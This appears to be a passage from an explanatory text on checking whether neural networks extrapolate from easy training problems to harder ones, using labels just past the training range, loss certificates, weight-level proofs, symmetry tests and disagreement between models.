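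Pretraining is a reasonable explanation for a model's past success on hard problems. Using it to predict success on problems that nobody can grade requires separate evidence, because the model would do well on easy problems whether or not pretraining helped it with hard ones.

### Checking an assumption without labels for hard problems

The most direct check is to collect reliable labels just past the training range, as Aguilar and colleagues did to choose inputs for the sine wave. When the labels covered a wide enough band, they chose correctly at every noise level from 0.001 to 1. The equivalent for pretrained models is to test them on problems slightly beyond those that people can easily label.

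Labels from just past the training range test extrapolation only in the direction in which they were collected. Correct answers for routes of four and five hops are evidence about routes with more hops, but not about routes with heavier edges. Such labels are available wherever a program can compute the answer or experts can grade slightly harder work. For unseen pairings, someone has to measure a few of the missing pairs. For a new operation, there may be no examples just past the training range to label, as with the question about spending £20 on pens and pads, which isn't a slightly harder multiplication.

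A training loss close enough to its known minimum can also certify that a network will extrapolate, as it does for Nerem and colleagues' shortest-path networks. This requires no labels outside the training set. The certificate covers heavier edges, more nodes and unseen pairings, and it covers longer routes with the error growth described above. Similar certificates exist for a few other algorithms. Nobody has proved one for a language model, where low loss on a large body of text doesn't single out one method of reasoning.

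Some networks are simple enough to check from their weights, like Mohsenvand's layers for deciding whether one person is another's ancestor. The proof that they work on texts of any length consists of two finite checks:

1. Every text whose correct answer is "no" corresponds to one small template with two kinds of people, the first person's descendants and everyone else. If the layer answers "no" on the template, it does so on all such texts.
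2. If the correct answer is "yes", a chain of parents links the two people. The check looks for a set of bits that the layer always rebuilds when it joins two halves of a chain. If there is one, each round can double the length of chain it recognises, so a chain of 1,000 statements needs ten rounds plus a fixed number.

These checks cover more items and more steps. They depend on the layer's discrete design and don't extend to a network that carries real numbers from round to round.

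Symmetry tests work on any neural network, as long as someone knows a change to the input that should not affect the answer. For example, on a map of one-way roads, one can add 3 to the length of every road out of a town and subtract 3 from every road into it. Routes through the town keep their length, all routes that start there get 3 longer, and all routes that end there get 3 shorter, so the shortest route between any two towns stays the same. When Mohsenvand recoded the numbers in ways that preserve the correct answer, a general network changed up to 636 of its 2,048 Bellman–Ford answers. For each change, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, unless two routes tie. Passing such a test proves much less, since a network that always gives the same answer would also pass.

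Disagreements between trained models can help find gaps in the easy training data. For the task of finding strongly connected components, Mohsenvand took 16-node graphs, changed them one edge at a time, and kept those on which three trained models disagreed. Adding these graphs, with their correct labels, to the training set raised accuracy on 64-node graphs from 90.0% to 97.1%, nearly as much as the hand-designed graphs had. The method requires labels only for small graphs, but it can find only mistakes that also occur on small graphs. The errors that remained on 64-node graphs almost never appeared among the disagreements on 16-node graphs.
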